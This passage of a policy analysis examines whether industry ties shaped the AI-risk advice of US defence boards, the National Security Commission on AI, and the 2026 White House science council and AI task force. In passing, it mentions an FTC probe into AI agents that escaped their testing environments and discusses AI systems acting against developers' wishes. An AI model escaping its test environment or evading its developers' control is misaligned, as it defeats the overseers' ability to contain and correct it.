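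A panel's mandate does not fully determine its advice, however. JASON's sponsor also assumed that the Pentagon should develop general AI, yet JASON advised it to spend modestly. But JASON chose its own members, whereas the Pentagon chose both the Defense Science Board's members and its questions, so nobody can fully separate the effects of membership from those of the mandate.

### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

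The Defense Innovation Board is a useful comparison because it had stronger ties to the technology industry and was asked a very different question. The Pentagon set it up in 2016 to bring in ideas from business. Its past members include the media owner Michael Bloomberg, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who also chaired the National Security Commission on AI, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*.

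In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on software that analysed drone footage for the military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Pentagon leaders asked the innovation board for ethical principles for AI. After holding public listening sessions, the board proposed five principles in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted them, with changes, in February 2020.

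Under these principles, people remain responsible for what military AI does, and the department tries to minimise unintended bias. Staff must understand how the systems work and be able to audit them. Each system needs a defined use and testing throughout its life. The last principle, which the board called "governable", requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The board's draft mentioned "escalatory" behaviour, the danger missing from the science board's 2016 recommendations, but the Pentagon's final version left the word out.

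A board with strong industry ties produced safeguards when officials asked for them, but this does not show that its members had no stake in the outcome. The principles don't prohibit any weapon, and they could help technology companies sell to the military without another revolt by their engineers. A panel of human rights lawyers would probably have written stricter principles, which the Pentagon would probably not have adopted.

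The principles have since lost influence. Washington Technology reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them. The strategy instead gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. An official defended the policy, saying that the Pentagon, not its suppliers, should decide on lawful uses and safeguards.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in October 2026 that putting the principles into practice had also been slow. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the Pentagon put in charge of responsible AI in 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials also told the auditors that AI projects, including some weapons, did not always follow the department's guidelines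 closely, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

Both of the science board's studies recommended stronger testing, but in May 2025 the Pentagon also roughly halved the office that oversees the armed services' weapons tests. A former official told Washington Technology that the cut need not matter, because the services do the initial testing and have strong reason not to harm their own troops.

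### Two dismissals and a merger

Members of the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board had little job security. In the last weeks of the first Trump administration, officials put several of the president's political allies on Pentagon advisory boards. Early in 2021 the new secretary of defense, Lloyd Austin, responded by removing hundreds of members, suspending most of the boards and ordering a review of them all. The science and innovation boards later resumed work with new members. In 2025 the next secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the members again, a year before the White House dismissed the National Science Board's members. Austin could say he was undoing political appointments, but both times the advisers lost their seats because the administration had changed.

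On 29 January 2026 Hegseth merged the two boards into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Pentagon, announced the merger in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), which promises an end to "indecisive overlapping groups". In a post that MeriTalk quoted, the Pentagon's technology office said the new board would provide "a single, authoritative voice on innovation". The old boards did overlap, and both wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster. But a government learns more from two advisers with different leanings than from one, and the innovation board had given the Pentagon advice on AI that the science board had not.

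Under its charter, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board is closely controlled by the Pentagon. The board works on written tasks from the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering. The federal officer assigned to the board and the board's staff draw up a shortlist of candidates. The under secretary reviews it in consultation with the official who handles relations with the White House, and the secretary or deputy secretary then appoints the members, whose terms must be renewed every year. The department can also change the membership to suit the work it assigns. This makes sense when the subject changes from missiles to software, but it also lets officials choose the members after deciding what to ask them.

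The board's outside members all serve as special government employees rather than representatives, so none may openly sit on behalf of an industry. The board also takes no part in decisions about individual purchases, where conflicts of interest would be greatest.

By the end of May 2026 the board had 33 of its possible 40 members. The Department of War published their names and titles but not their employers, so any sorting by background is approximate. Fifteen are listed with doctorates, eight with retired military ranks, and five of these with both. At least ten have held senior government posts. They include Christopher Miller, who was briefly acting secretary of defense; David Norquist, a former deputy secretary; and Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman, both former directors of DARPA.

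The chair, Milan Nikolich, used to oversee the Pentagon's research on machine learning and other fields, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Milan (Mitch) Nikolich*. He and another member, James Gosler, both work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university laboratory that does mainly defence research (*Johns Hopkins APL Experts Named*). Shaun Maguire and Bryant Wysocki come from business. Maguire is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and has invested in AI companies, and Wysocki runs a private research firm.

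Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist at the University of Illinois who was President Trump's science adviser in his first term, appears to be the board's only working university professor, although its *Board Membership* page lists academia among the places members come from. Professors make up a far smaller share of the board than in 2012, or even in 2016. Current members Coleman, Gosler and Michael Anastasio, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, worked on the 2016 autonomy study, and two other members briefed it.

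The first assignments had little to do with AI risk. Congress had ordered studies of Kwajalein Atoll and the Reagan Test Site, a missile range in the Marshall Islands, and the department also asked the board how to deliver software faster and more securely. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's website lists the use of generative AI among recent study topics, but the list seems to describe its predecessors' work, and the merged board does not appear to have published anything on the dangers of AI. It cannot start such a study on its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who sponsors it, or one of his two superiors would have to request one in writing.

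## Did industry members shape what the National Security Commission on AI concluded?

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became chairman of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in January 2019. He was already chairing the Defense Innovation Board, according to Doubleday's *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI* (2019). His vice chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense when the Defense Science Board wrote its 2016 study of autonomy. Four other members were senior figures at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. In March 2021 the commission called for tens of billions of dollars in AI spending and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The industry members may well have softened its advice on the data that companies collect. There is much less evidence that they shaped its views on weapons or catastrophic risk.

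### The mandate and the seats

Congress created the commission in a defence law that President Trump signed in August 2018. The law required members to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for American security and defence. NSCAI (2020) lists ten topics for the commission. Six concern competition, such as keeping a technological lead, attracting talent and sharing data. One covers the risks of military AI, including the laws of war and the danger of escalation, and another covers ethics. Members also had to consider how AI would evolve and how to manage it, and they could add anything else relevant to "the common defense".

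They were therefore free to discuss AI catastrophes. But Congress had already decided that the country needed more AI, as the Pentagon had when it commissioned the Defense Science Board's studies.

Inside Defense reported that the secretary of defense filled two of the 15 seats, the secretary of commerce filled one, and congressional leaders filled the rest. In practice, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six committees chose one member apiece. According to NSCAI, three Republican committee chairmen each nominated one of Schmidt, Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon, a Democrat nominated Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the secretary of defense, James Mattis, nominated Andrew Moore of Google. No one packed the commission or was responsible for its overall balance.

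The table sorts the members by main job, using NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*.

| Main job | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore | 4 |
| Philanthropy and private investment | Schmidt | 1 |
| Technology investment firms | Chris Darby, Gilman Louie | 2 |
| Non-profit research institutes | Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, William Mark | 3 |
| Universities | José-Marie Griffiths, Jason Matheny | 2 |
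| Consulting, after senior government posts | Mignon Clyburn, Katharina McFarland, Work | 3 |

On this count, 11 of the 15 members came from outside the technology companies. That majority shrinks to eight if industry members include investors and directors as well as employees. Schmidt invested in AI companies, Louie was a venture capitalist, and McFarland was a director of one defence contractor, SAIC, and advised another, Raytheon. Only six members remain outside industry if Darby and Mark are counted too. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in start-ups on behalf of the intelligence agencies. Mark's division at the research institute SRI licensed its inventions to companies and had created the firm behind the voice assistant Siri.

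Matheny was the only member whose official biography mentioned work on existential risk, which he did at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. No member's main job was at a civil liberties group, though Clyburn, a former telecommunications regulator, probably came closest.

### What the commission said about risk

NSCAI's *The Final Report* is a plan for "winning the artificial intelligence era". In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete". But the report also contains a good deal about danger.

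NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists five threats that enemies had already developed or soon would. Enemies could use AI to write propaganda tailored to each reader, or to sift stolen and purchased personal data for people to blackmail. They could launch cyber attacks with malicious software that keeps changing its form. They could corrupt the data that American AI systems learn from, or trick those systems in other ways. AI might also help someone engineer a pathogen "for lethality or to target a genetic profile". In every case a hostile state or group does the harm, and the list does not include an AI system causing a disaster by itself.

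The commission dealt with accidents mainly in its chapters on weapons and testing. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* it made four judgments:

- Militaries can use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use.
- The Pentagon's existing procedures are capable of ensuring that American weapons of this kind are safe and reliable.
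- There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
- The commission "does not support a global prohibition" of these weapons.

The commission warned that the unchecked spread of autonomous weapons could cause conflicts to escalate unintentionally. It recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, seek similar pledges from Russia and China, and hold talks with both countries about AI in a crisis. It also wanted common standards among allies, research on verifying future arms control agreements, and features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon.

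NSCAI's testing chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, takes its main idea from an international engineering standard. People need grounds for trusting a system before they depend on it, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The commission wrote that AI systems are often brittle at the edges of their competence, that those edges are hard to locate in advance, and that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. It recommended measures including continuous testing, teams that try to break the systems, a full-time official for responsible AI in every national security agency, and common metrics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

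The commission opens that chapter by arguing, as the Defense Science Board might have, that if AI often fails, leaders will not adopt it and Congress will not fund it. But the members also wanted the government to be able to "prevent inadvertent disasters".

The two chapters are difficult to reconcile. The commission concludes in one that the Pentagon's existing procedures are good enough to guarantee safe autonomous weapons, and in the other that traditional testing is not sufficient for AI and the government needs "an entirely new type". Perhaps the members meant that officials following the existing rules would refuse to approve a weapon they could not test, but this seems optimistic because the members were also urging the military to move faster.

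On surveillance, the commission recommended procedures but left it to others to set limits. Agencies would assess the risks of their AI systems, an independent auditor would check them, an existing privacy board would gain powers over AI, and a task force would consider what legal restrictions to recommend. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had sued the commission, accepted that these were key safeguards but objected that none of them restricted any use of AI (EPIC). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine was more favorable and put "Enhanced Protection of Privacy" in the title of its summary, *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021).

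The commission said little about AGI. It described the AI of the time as narrow, but said more general systems might bring sudden leaps in ability and new risks, which the government should watch for. This was more careful than JASON's remark in 2017 that fears of existential threats seemed uninformed, but it did not lead to any major recommendation.

### What safety researchers asked for

Five months before its final report, the commission received a joint comment from three research groups that work on catastrophic risk: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In the Future of Life Institute's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), the groups agreed that the United States should invest in AI and try to keep its lead, but objected to making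 rivalry with China and Russia the sole focus.

| What the three groups asked for | What the commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of AI that controls very destructive weapons, above all nuclear ones | A statement that only humans can authorise nuclear use, and pledges from Russia and China |
| Safety talks and emergency lines with rival countries | Talks with Russia and China, but no emergency lines among its main steps |
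| Pandemics as part of the commission's main work | Engineered pathogens among the five main threats |
| More money for AI safety research | More money for research on security, reliability and understanding how AI systems work |
| Tests that cover unlikely but catastrophic failures, with outside review | Continuous testing and "aggressive stress testing", with no special rule for catastrophic failures |
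| A presidential order on autonomous weapons and a study of possible bans | Opposition to a global ban |
| Intelligence forecasts that pay particular attention to AGI | General advice to monitor progress |
| AI research on climate change, as a security problem | No place for climate among the five main threats |

The overlap is considerable, but it does not show that the comment changed anyone's mind. In a July 2020 memo (NSCAI 2020), the commission had already urged the Pentagon to develop a framework for testing AI. It had proposed a standing body of ethics experts that spring, and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, had already written about pathogens engineered as weapons. The ideas that would have been new to the commission's published work, such as testing for rare catastrophes and forecasting AGI, mostly did not appear in its main recommendations.

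The groups also asked members to publish separate findings if they could not agree on autonomous weapons. The members voted unanimously for the whole report, so the public never learned whether any had doubts.

### The case for capture

EPIC also made the fullest case against the commission. Winters (2022), a lawyer at EPIC, pointed out in *Playing Both Sides* that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from the commission's advice. While the commission was working, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were fighting, partly in court, over a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, and in December 2022 it made Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies with executives on the commission, eligible for a share of the replacement, worth up to $9 billion. They were the four obvious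 American suppliers, so they would probably have been chosen regardless of who sat on the commission.

Beyond cloud contracts, the commission also wanted annual non-defence research funding to reach $32 billion by 2026, Defense One (2021) reported. The Biden administration's request for civilian AI research in 2022 was $1.7 billion, about 5% of that. "We need more money, more talent, stronger leadership," Schmidt said, according to VentureBeat.

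Schmidt had more at stake than most members. Winters lists him as an early and substantial investor in Rebellion Defense, a company that makes AI for the military and has won several government contracts. He also held a fifth of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and shares in Abacus.AI, an AI start-up. Some entries on Winters's list are not relevant to the commission. SandboxAQ, for example, split from Google's parent company only in 2022, after the commission had closed, and the Broad Institute, whose board Schmidt chaired, is a non-profit that does biomedical research. An October 2022 article, which Newsio reposted, reported that Schmidt also invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission, without disclosing it to the public.

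The chairman filed an ethics disclosure with the government that ran to 38 pages, when such forms are usually no longer than a dozen, according to EPIC (2021). The government withheld all of it. Confidentiality is normal for outside advisers, so the secrecy is not suspicious in itself, but readers of the final report could not discount the chairman's advice for his interests without knowing what they were.

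Schmidt also had unusual access to politicians. In a June 2019 email, which EPIC (2021) obtained, he and Work thanked staff of the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders for hosting a briefing on AI, and wrote that they were "delighted" and "a little shocked" by how many people had come. By September 2021 the commission was claiming on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills.

After the commission closed in October 2021, three of its leaders, Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation with a similar purpose, with money from a fund belonging to Schmidt and his wife. Winters reports that the project soon published a blog post dismissing protective AI regulation as a product of "FOMO", the fear of missing out, and "virtue signaling". Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, also indirectly paid the salaries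 of some staff in the White House science office.

All this shows that Schmidt, a very rich man, wanted the government to adopt a set of views and had several ways of promoting them. It is not evidence that he held those views for the money. His fortune came mainly from Google, and losing his stake in Rebellion Defense would hardly have affected it. Someone who sincerely believed in an AI race with China would have behaved in much the same way. As with doctors on a drug company's advisory board, which way an adviser leans matters more to the person receiving the advice than why.

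### The case for the commission

No official body has found that Schmidt broke any ethics rule, but this is limited reassurance because conflict-of-interest law barely covers advice on broad policy.

Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records a unanimous vote, which is better evidence. Griffiths, the president of a public university in South Dakota, had no obvious reason to sign a report that mainly served Amazon. Neither did Chien, who worked on software for spacecraft, or Clyburn. But if the other members valued unanimity, Schmidt and the four executives could have kept out a recommendation that hurt their companies just by objecting.

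Some of the commission's advice went against the companies' interests. It warned about the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms, and it proposed a national research infrastructure that would give other researchers access to computing power. But some companies could also benefit from that infrastructure, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest sellers of cloud computing and could supply the computers.

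The commission also had ties outside industry. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) covered Matheny's time in the White House, which began the month the commission published its final report. Matheny and people he hired there had links to a non-profit funded by a major investor in the AI company Anthropic, and the staff went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. Matheny had the strongest background in catastrophic risk of any commissioner, so replacing the commission's executives with people like him would also have drawn accusations of conflicts of interest.

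The strongest argument for the members is that they got a lot right. They expected AI to make hacking faster and more automated, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. They expected large amounts of convincing machine-made text, pictures and video, which arrived within two years. They wanted the United States to revive its chip industry, and in 2022 Congress voted about $52 billion for it.

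The commission's advice on nuclear weapons was also good. It asked the Pentagon to affirm human control in its next Nuclear Posture Review, and the Pentagon did so in 2022. Two years later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On testing, a National Academies committee repeated the commission's recommendation almost word for word in its 2023 report advising the Air Force, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*.

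The commission's judgment that the Pentagon's existing procedures were adequate has held up less well, given the auditors' 2026 findings described in the previous section. The commission also left out AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative, now one of the main worries about frontier AI. JASON, which had no industry members, and the Defense Science Board, which had many, had also paid little attention to that danger.

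### The lawsuit

The members did much of their work in private. They first met as a full commission on 11 March 2019, and by mid-January 2020 they had held five full meetings that were neither open to the public nor announced in the Federal Register. They also received more than 100 briefings in their first year. EPIC (2020) put the total at more than 200 closed meetings, including those with technology companies.

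EPIC requested the commission's papers from the Pentagon in February 2019 and from the commission in September, then sued both later that month. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order an immediate release. On 3 December he ruled that the commission was an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The commission handed over its first 105 pages in January 2020.

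After this defeat, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its rule on open meetings did not apply. The US District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed on 1 June 2020. Judge McFadden compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because one law made it disclose its past records and the other made it open its future meetings.

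McFadden also rejected the lawyers' second argument, that the Act exempts groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Congress had classed the commissioners as federal employees, but he held that they were neither permanent nor part-time, because the commission had a fixed closing date and they met only occasionally, since they all had other jobs. If he had accepted the argument, an agency could have avoided the Act by putting private citizens on the payroll for a few days.

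After the ruling, the public could watch the commission at work. NSCAI's *Preface* lists five public sessions, streamed online and lasting about 15 hours in all, along with more than 700 pages of drafts for comment and more than 2,500 pages of released records. It names transparency and "the need for action" as the commission's two guiding principles. For the first year, the commission clearly put action ahead of transparency.

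The ruling came about 15 months into the commission's two years of work, after it had published an initial report, an interim report and a set of recommendations to Congress. The interim report, from November 2019, contains the sentence "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction", which the three safety groups later criticised. By the time of the ruling, the commission had formed its position, and the public could comment only on how it was expressed.

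EPIC had sued over secrecy, so the court never considered whether the commission's membership was "fairly balanced", and nobody else sued on that ground.

### What the records show

The released documents reveal little about industry influence. Google's Andrew Moore led the commission's working group on research, but his emails, which EPIC (2020) published, are mostly about travel, passwords and his security clearance form. The government redacted the substance of his discussions with staff.

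The emails show that the commission's staff proposed a two-hour programme for the group's first meeting, in May 2019, and sent it to Moore for approval. They planned to show it next to Schmidt and Horvitz, so the first three commissioners to see it would be a Google executive, a former Google chief executive and a Microsoft scientist. Academics would present trends in AI research and a 20-year plan for funding it, and a data company called Govini would describe the Pentagon's spending. Moore's main request was for figures on how many people were starting careers in computer science, broken down by sex and nationality if possible. The staff also drafted his remarks to the full commission. This doesn't look like a company dictating policy, but a group that begins with a plan for more research funding will probably end up recommending it.

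Other papers attracted more attention. In an unsigned report on surveillance in China, the author wrote that "Mass surveillance is a killer application" for AI, but also described the consequences in China as "draconian". The report doesn't show what the commissioners thought. A presentation from outside the commission recommended software that screens job applicants by analysing them on video, a technique that Winters says nobody can currently make accurate or free of bias.

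A footnote in the commission's interim report sharply criticised the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts what companies may do with personal data. EPIC obtained emails discussing the footnote, but the government had removed the writers' names. It would be fairly direct evidence that an industry member had shaped the text if a Google or Amazon employee had asked for the criticism, but not if a member of staff had written it unprompted.

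Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that a judgment changed and that industry caused the change. Anyone can see what changed between NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), published that January, and the March 2021 version. But the government withheld most of the material that would show who asked for the changes.

### A commission without executives

Another way to look for industry influence is to ask which passages would probably have been different without Schmidt and the four executives.

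The commission would almost certainly have opposed a ban on autonomous weapons even without its industry members. The US government already opposed one, and Work and McFarland had held senior posts in the Pentagon until 2017. They also had more reason than any technology executive to believe that the department's procedures were sound, because they had helped to run it. If that judgment was too generous, it is more likely because former officials were assessing their own institution than because of industry influence.

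The focus on competition with China would have stayed too, because Congress had written most of it into the mandate. The request for more research money might have been smaller, though five members worked for universities or research institutes, which would have received much of the money.

The executives probably influenced the commission's advice on personal data more than the rest of its advice. The commission argued that advertising technology had become a national security problem because a foreign government could buy or steal the profiles that companies build to sell advertisements. The obvious remedy is to let companies collect less, but the commission's main proposals on data restricted the government and foreign buyers, not the companies that gather the data, which include Google and Amazon. It recommended that government databases keep personal data no longer than necessary, that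 officials screen foreign investments for threats to privacy, and that any new privacy law take account of national security, for example by limiting what hostile foreigners can buy.

The commission took a similar approach to propaganda on social media. It noted that the algorithms that rank posts can spread false information, then proposed a government task force, research on detecting fakes and technical standards for tracing where a picture came from. None of these proposals would have required Google, which owns YouTube, to change how it ranks videos.

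Industry ties may not explain why the commission's main recommendations did not discuss limits on data collection. Its subject was national security, and other committees in Congress normally handle general privacy law. Many American officials with no ties to industry also disliked the European law. But a clause let the members consider anything relevant to defence, and they had just declared commercial data a defence problem. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (2021), an advocacy group, told them before the final vote that the United States was the only democracy without a comprehensive federal privacy law. If a privacy lawyer had held one of the five seats, the commission would probably at least have discussed limits on collection in its main recommendations, and might have had to publish a dissent.

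It is harder to tell whether industry members shaped what the commission concluded about catastrophic risk. Replacing the executives with professors like those who advised the Pentagon through JASON would probably have made the commission more dismissive of that risk. Replacing them with members of the three safety groups would have brought in tests for rare disasters and a serious discussion of AGI, but probably not rules for AI companies, because nearly all the groups' proposals in 2020 were for the government. They wanted the Pentagon to buy only AI that met safety standards, but they did not ask the commission to license developers or to require tests before companies released models to the public.

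## Who is assessing AI risk for the White House in 2026?

In October 2026, the White House asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess the risks of AI. Nearly all of the council's members are technology executives, who were a minority on the earlier National Security Commission on AI. Safra Catz of Oracle sat on the commission and now sits on the council, along with Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison. The council had not published its report by early December, so for now outsiders can judge only its members, its instructions and the officials it works for.

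### The members

President Trump restarted the council in January 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said it would have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, and would champion new investment and "the elimination of bureaucratic barriers". Trump's order also required members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). He did not name any members until 14 months after restarting the council.

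*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists the 13 people chosen for the council and their employers. The last column of the table shows how each member could gain or lose from a judgment about frontier AI.

| Member | Position | Stake in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Meta builds frontier models |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google | Google builds frontier models and owns part of Anthropic |
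| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle | Oracle sells computing power to OpenAI |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair of Oracle | The same |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of AMD | AMD sells chips to OpenAI and has given it rights to acquire AMD shares |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive of Dell Technologies | Dell sells servers for AI data centres |
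| Marc Andreessen | Partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | The firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive of Oklo, a nuclear power company | Oklo hopes to power data centres; OpenAI's Sam Altman chaired it until 2025 |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Google and Nvidia have invested in the company |
| David Friedberg | Former chief executive of The Climate Corporation, a farm technology company | No large direct stake on record |
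| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase | No large direct stake on record |
| John Martinis | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara | None on record in AI; he co-founded a quantum computing company |

Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the only academic. At least nine of the others are billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*.

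Michael Kratsios and David Sacks co-chair the council. Kratsios runs the White House science office and used to be a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until earlier in 2026. In 2025 he received ethics waivers to work on AI and crypto policy while keeping some of his investments. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest.

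The White House said in March that it would appoint more members to the council "in the near future". Press reports on the council's AI study in October mention no new members. If all 11 open seats went to university scientists, academics would still hold only half of the 24 seats.

### How earlier councils differed

Taylor found that eight of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term were university scientists, and only two of the others were chief executives. President Biden's council had 30 members, according to Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber of the American Institute of Physics. Excluding its chairs, 19 of 28 were academic researchers. The Biden White House counted 20 members of the National Academies on its council. The academies' existing members elect new ones for achievement in science, engineering or medicine. At least three members of the present council, Brin,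 Huang and Su, also belong, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

The industry members have changed too. Companies used to be represented by their chief technology officers or heads of research. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, sat on the Biden council, and its chief executive sits on the current one. A chief executive knows more than a chief scientist about contracts and customers, but probably less about how the technology fails. A chief executive also has a duty to shareholders and usually owns far more stock.

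Scientists' complaints about the new council are partly about losing their own seats. FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, asked how people with so little experience in science, research or policy could do the job. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that the council's membership has always reflected the president's priorities. Laura Greene, a physicist on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding".

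The professors did not produce a searching study of AI's dangers either. In May 2023 the Biden council set up a working group on generative AI, which, according to Executive Gov, was to consult the public and experts from all sectors. The council debated its main AI report in April 2024 at a meeting that anyone could watch online (PCAST, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The report was mostly about using AI to speed up research. Like the roboticists on the Defense Science Board, the professors recommended something that would help people like themselves, in this case wider access to computing power and data for researchers.

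### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, requested a risk study. Trump named the task force after the administration's new term for AI. In September he had dismissed as a hoax fears that a superintelligence might threaten human existence, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*.

Four officials lead Trump's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director and a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

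The Force has no statutory authority or budget, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Because no act of Congress created it, it can't fine a company or order one to hand over documents, but its members can use the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. That gives companies a reason to answer the Force's questions, though perhaps also to do so through lawyers.

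Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) reported that the Force set up three committees at its first meeting. Michael's committee is designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement. The Force also has to implement the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge. On 3 December it agreed with the companies on the first deadlines, including one for hiring outside auditors (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)).

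Its members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that new rules or slower development would reduce competition among frontier companies. Kupor told her that people in the administration had different views, but that there was "no daylight" between them and the president on the need to win.

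The Force is more likely than the council to bring views from outside industry to the White House, because its job includes dealing with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the industry can regulate itself effectively, but that the public will trust the result only if the government and others take part.

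### The risk report

The study covers cyber threats and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability", Gold reported. The last could include AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, which the National Security Commission on AI left out. But the phrase is vague, so the council could examine whether a developer can stop a model that disobeys its instructions, or only whether the developer can stop thieves from copying the model. The council's members will have a lot of influence over that choice.

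The three areas leave out surveillance and the concentration of economic power. They also leave out jobs, since the Force sent workforce questions to the Department of Labor.

Reuters reports that Sacks is leading the study. He had already given his opinion on much of what it covers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. In June 2026 he warned that overregulation could lose the United States its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He may be right on all three points, and a person with strong opinions can still run a fair study. But in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put known critics of its reactor study on the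 panel that reviewed it, and nobody has announced anything similar for Sacks's study.

The Force's own report, on AI's risks and opportunities and how the government should respond, is due within 120 days. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from the first meeting on 15 October, which makes the report due by about 12 February 2027. Press accounts give no separate deadline for the council and name no working group or outside contributors. On 3 December, Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, described the Force's assessment as still in progress.

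Four months is about a sixth of the time the National Security Commission on AI had, and busy chief executives will not write much of the text in that time. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, largely prepare its reports. The staff could make the report more careful than the list of members suggests, so it will matter a good deal who directs them. The council's executive director, the roboticist and AI policy expert Lynne Parker, left in August 2025, and FABBS found the following April that the White House had not announced a successor.

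The public may see little of this because the council's subcommittees generally don't have to hold open meetings. Drafts that show a warning becoming weaker or stronger might never be released.

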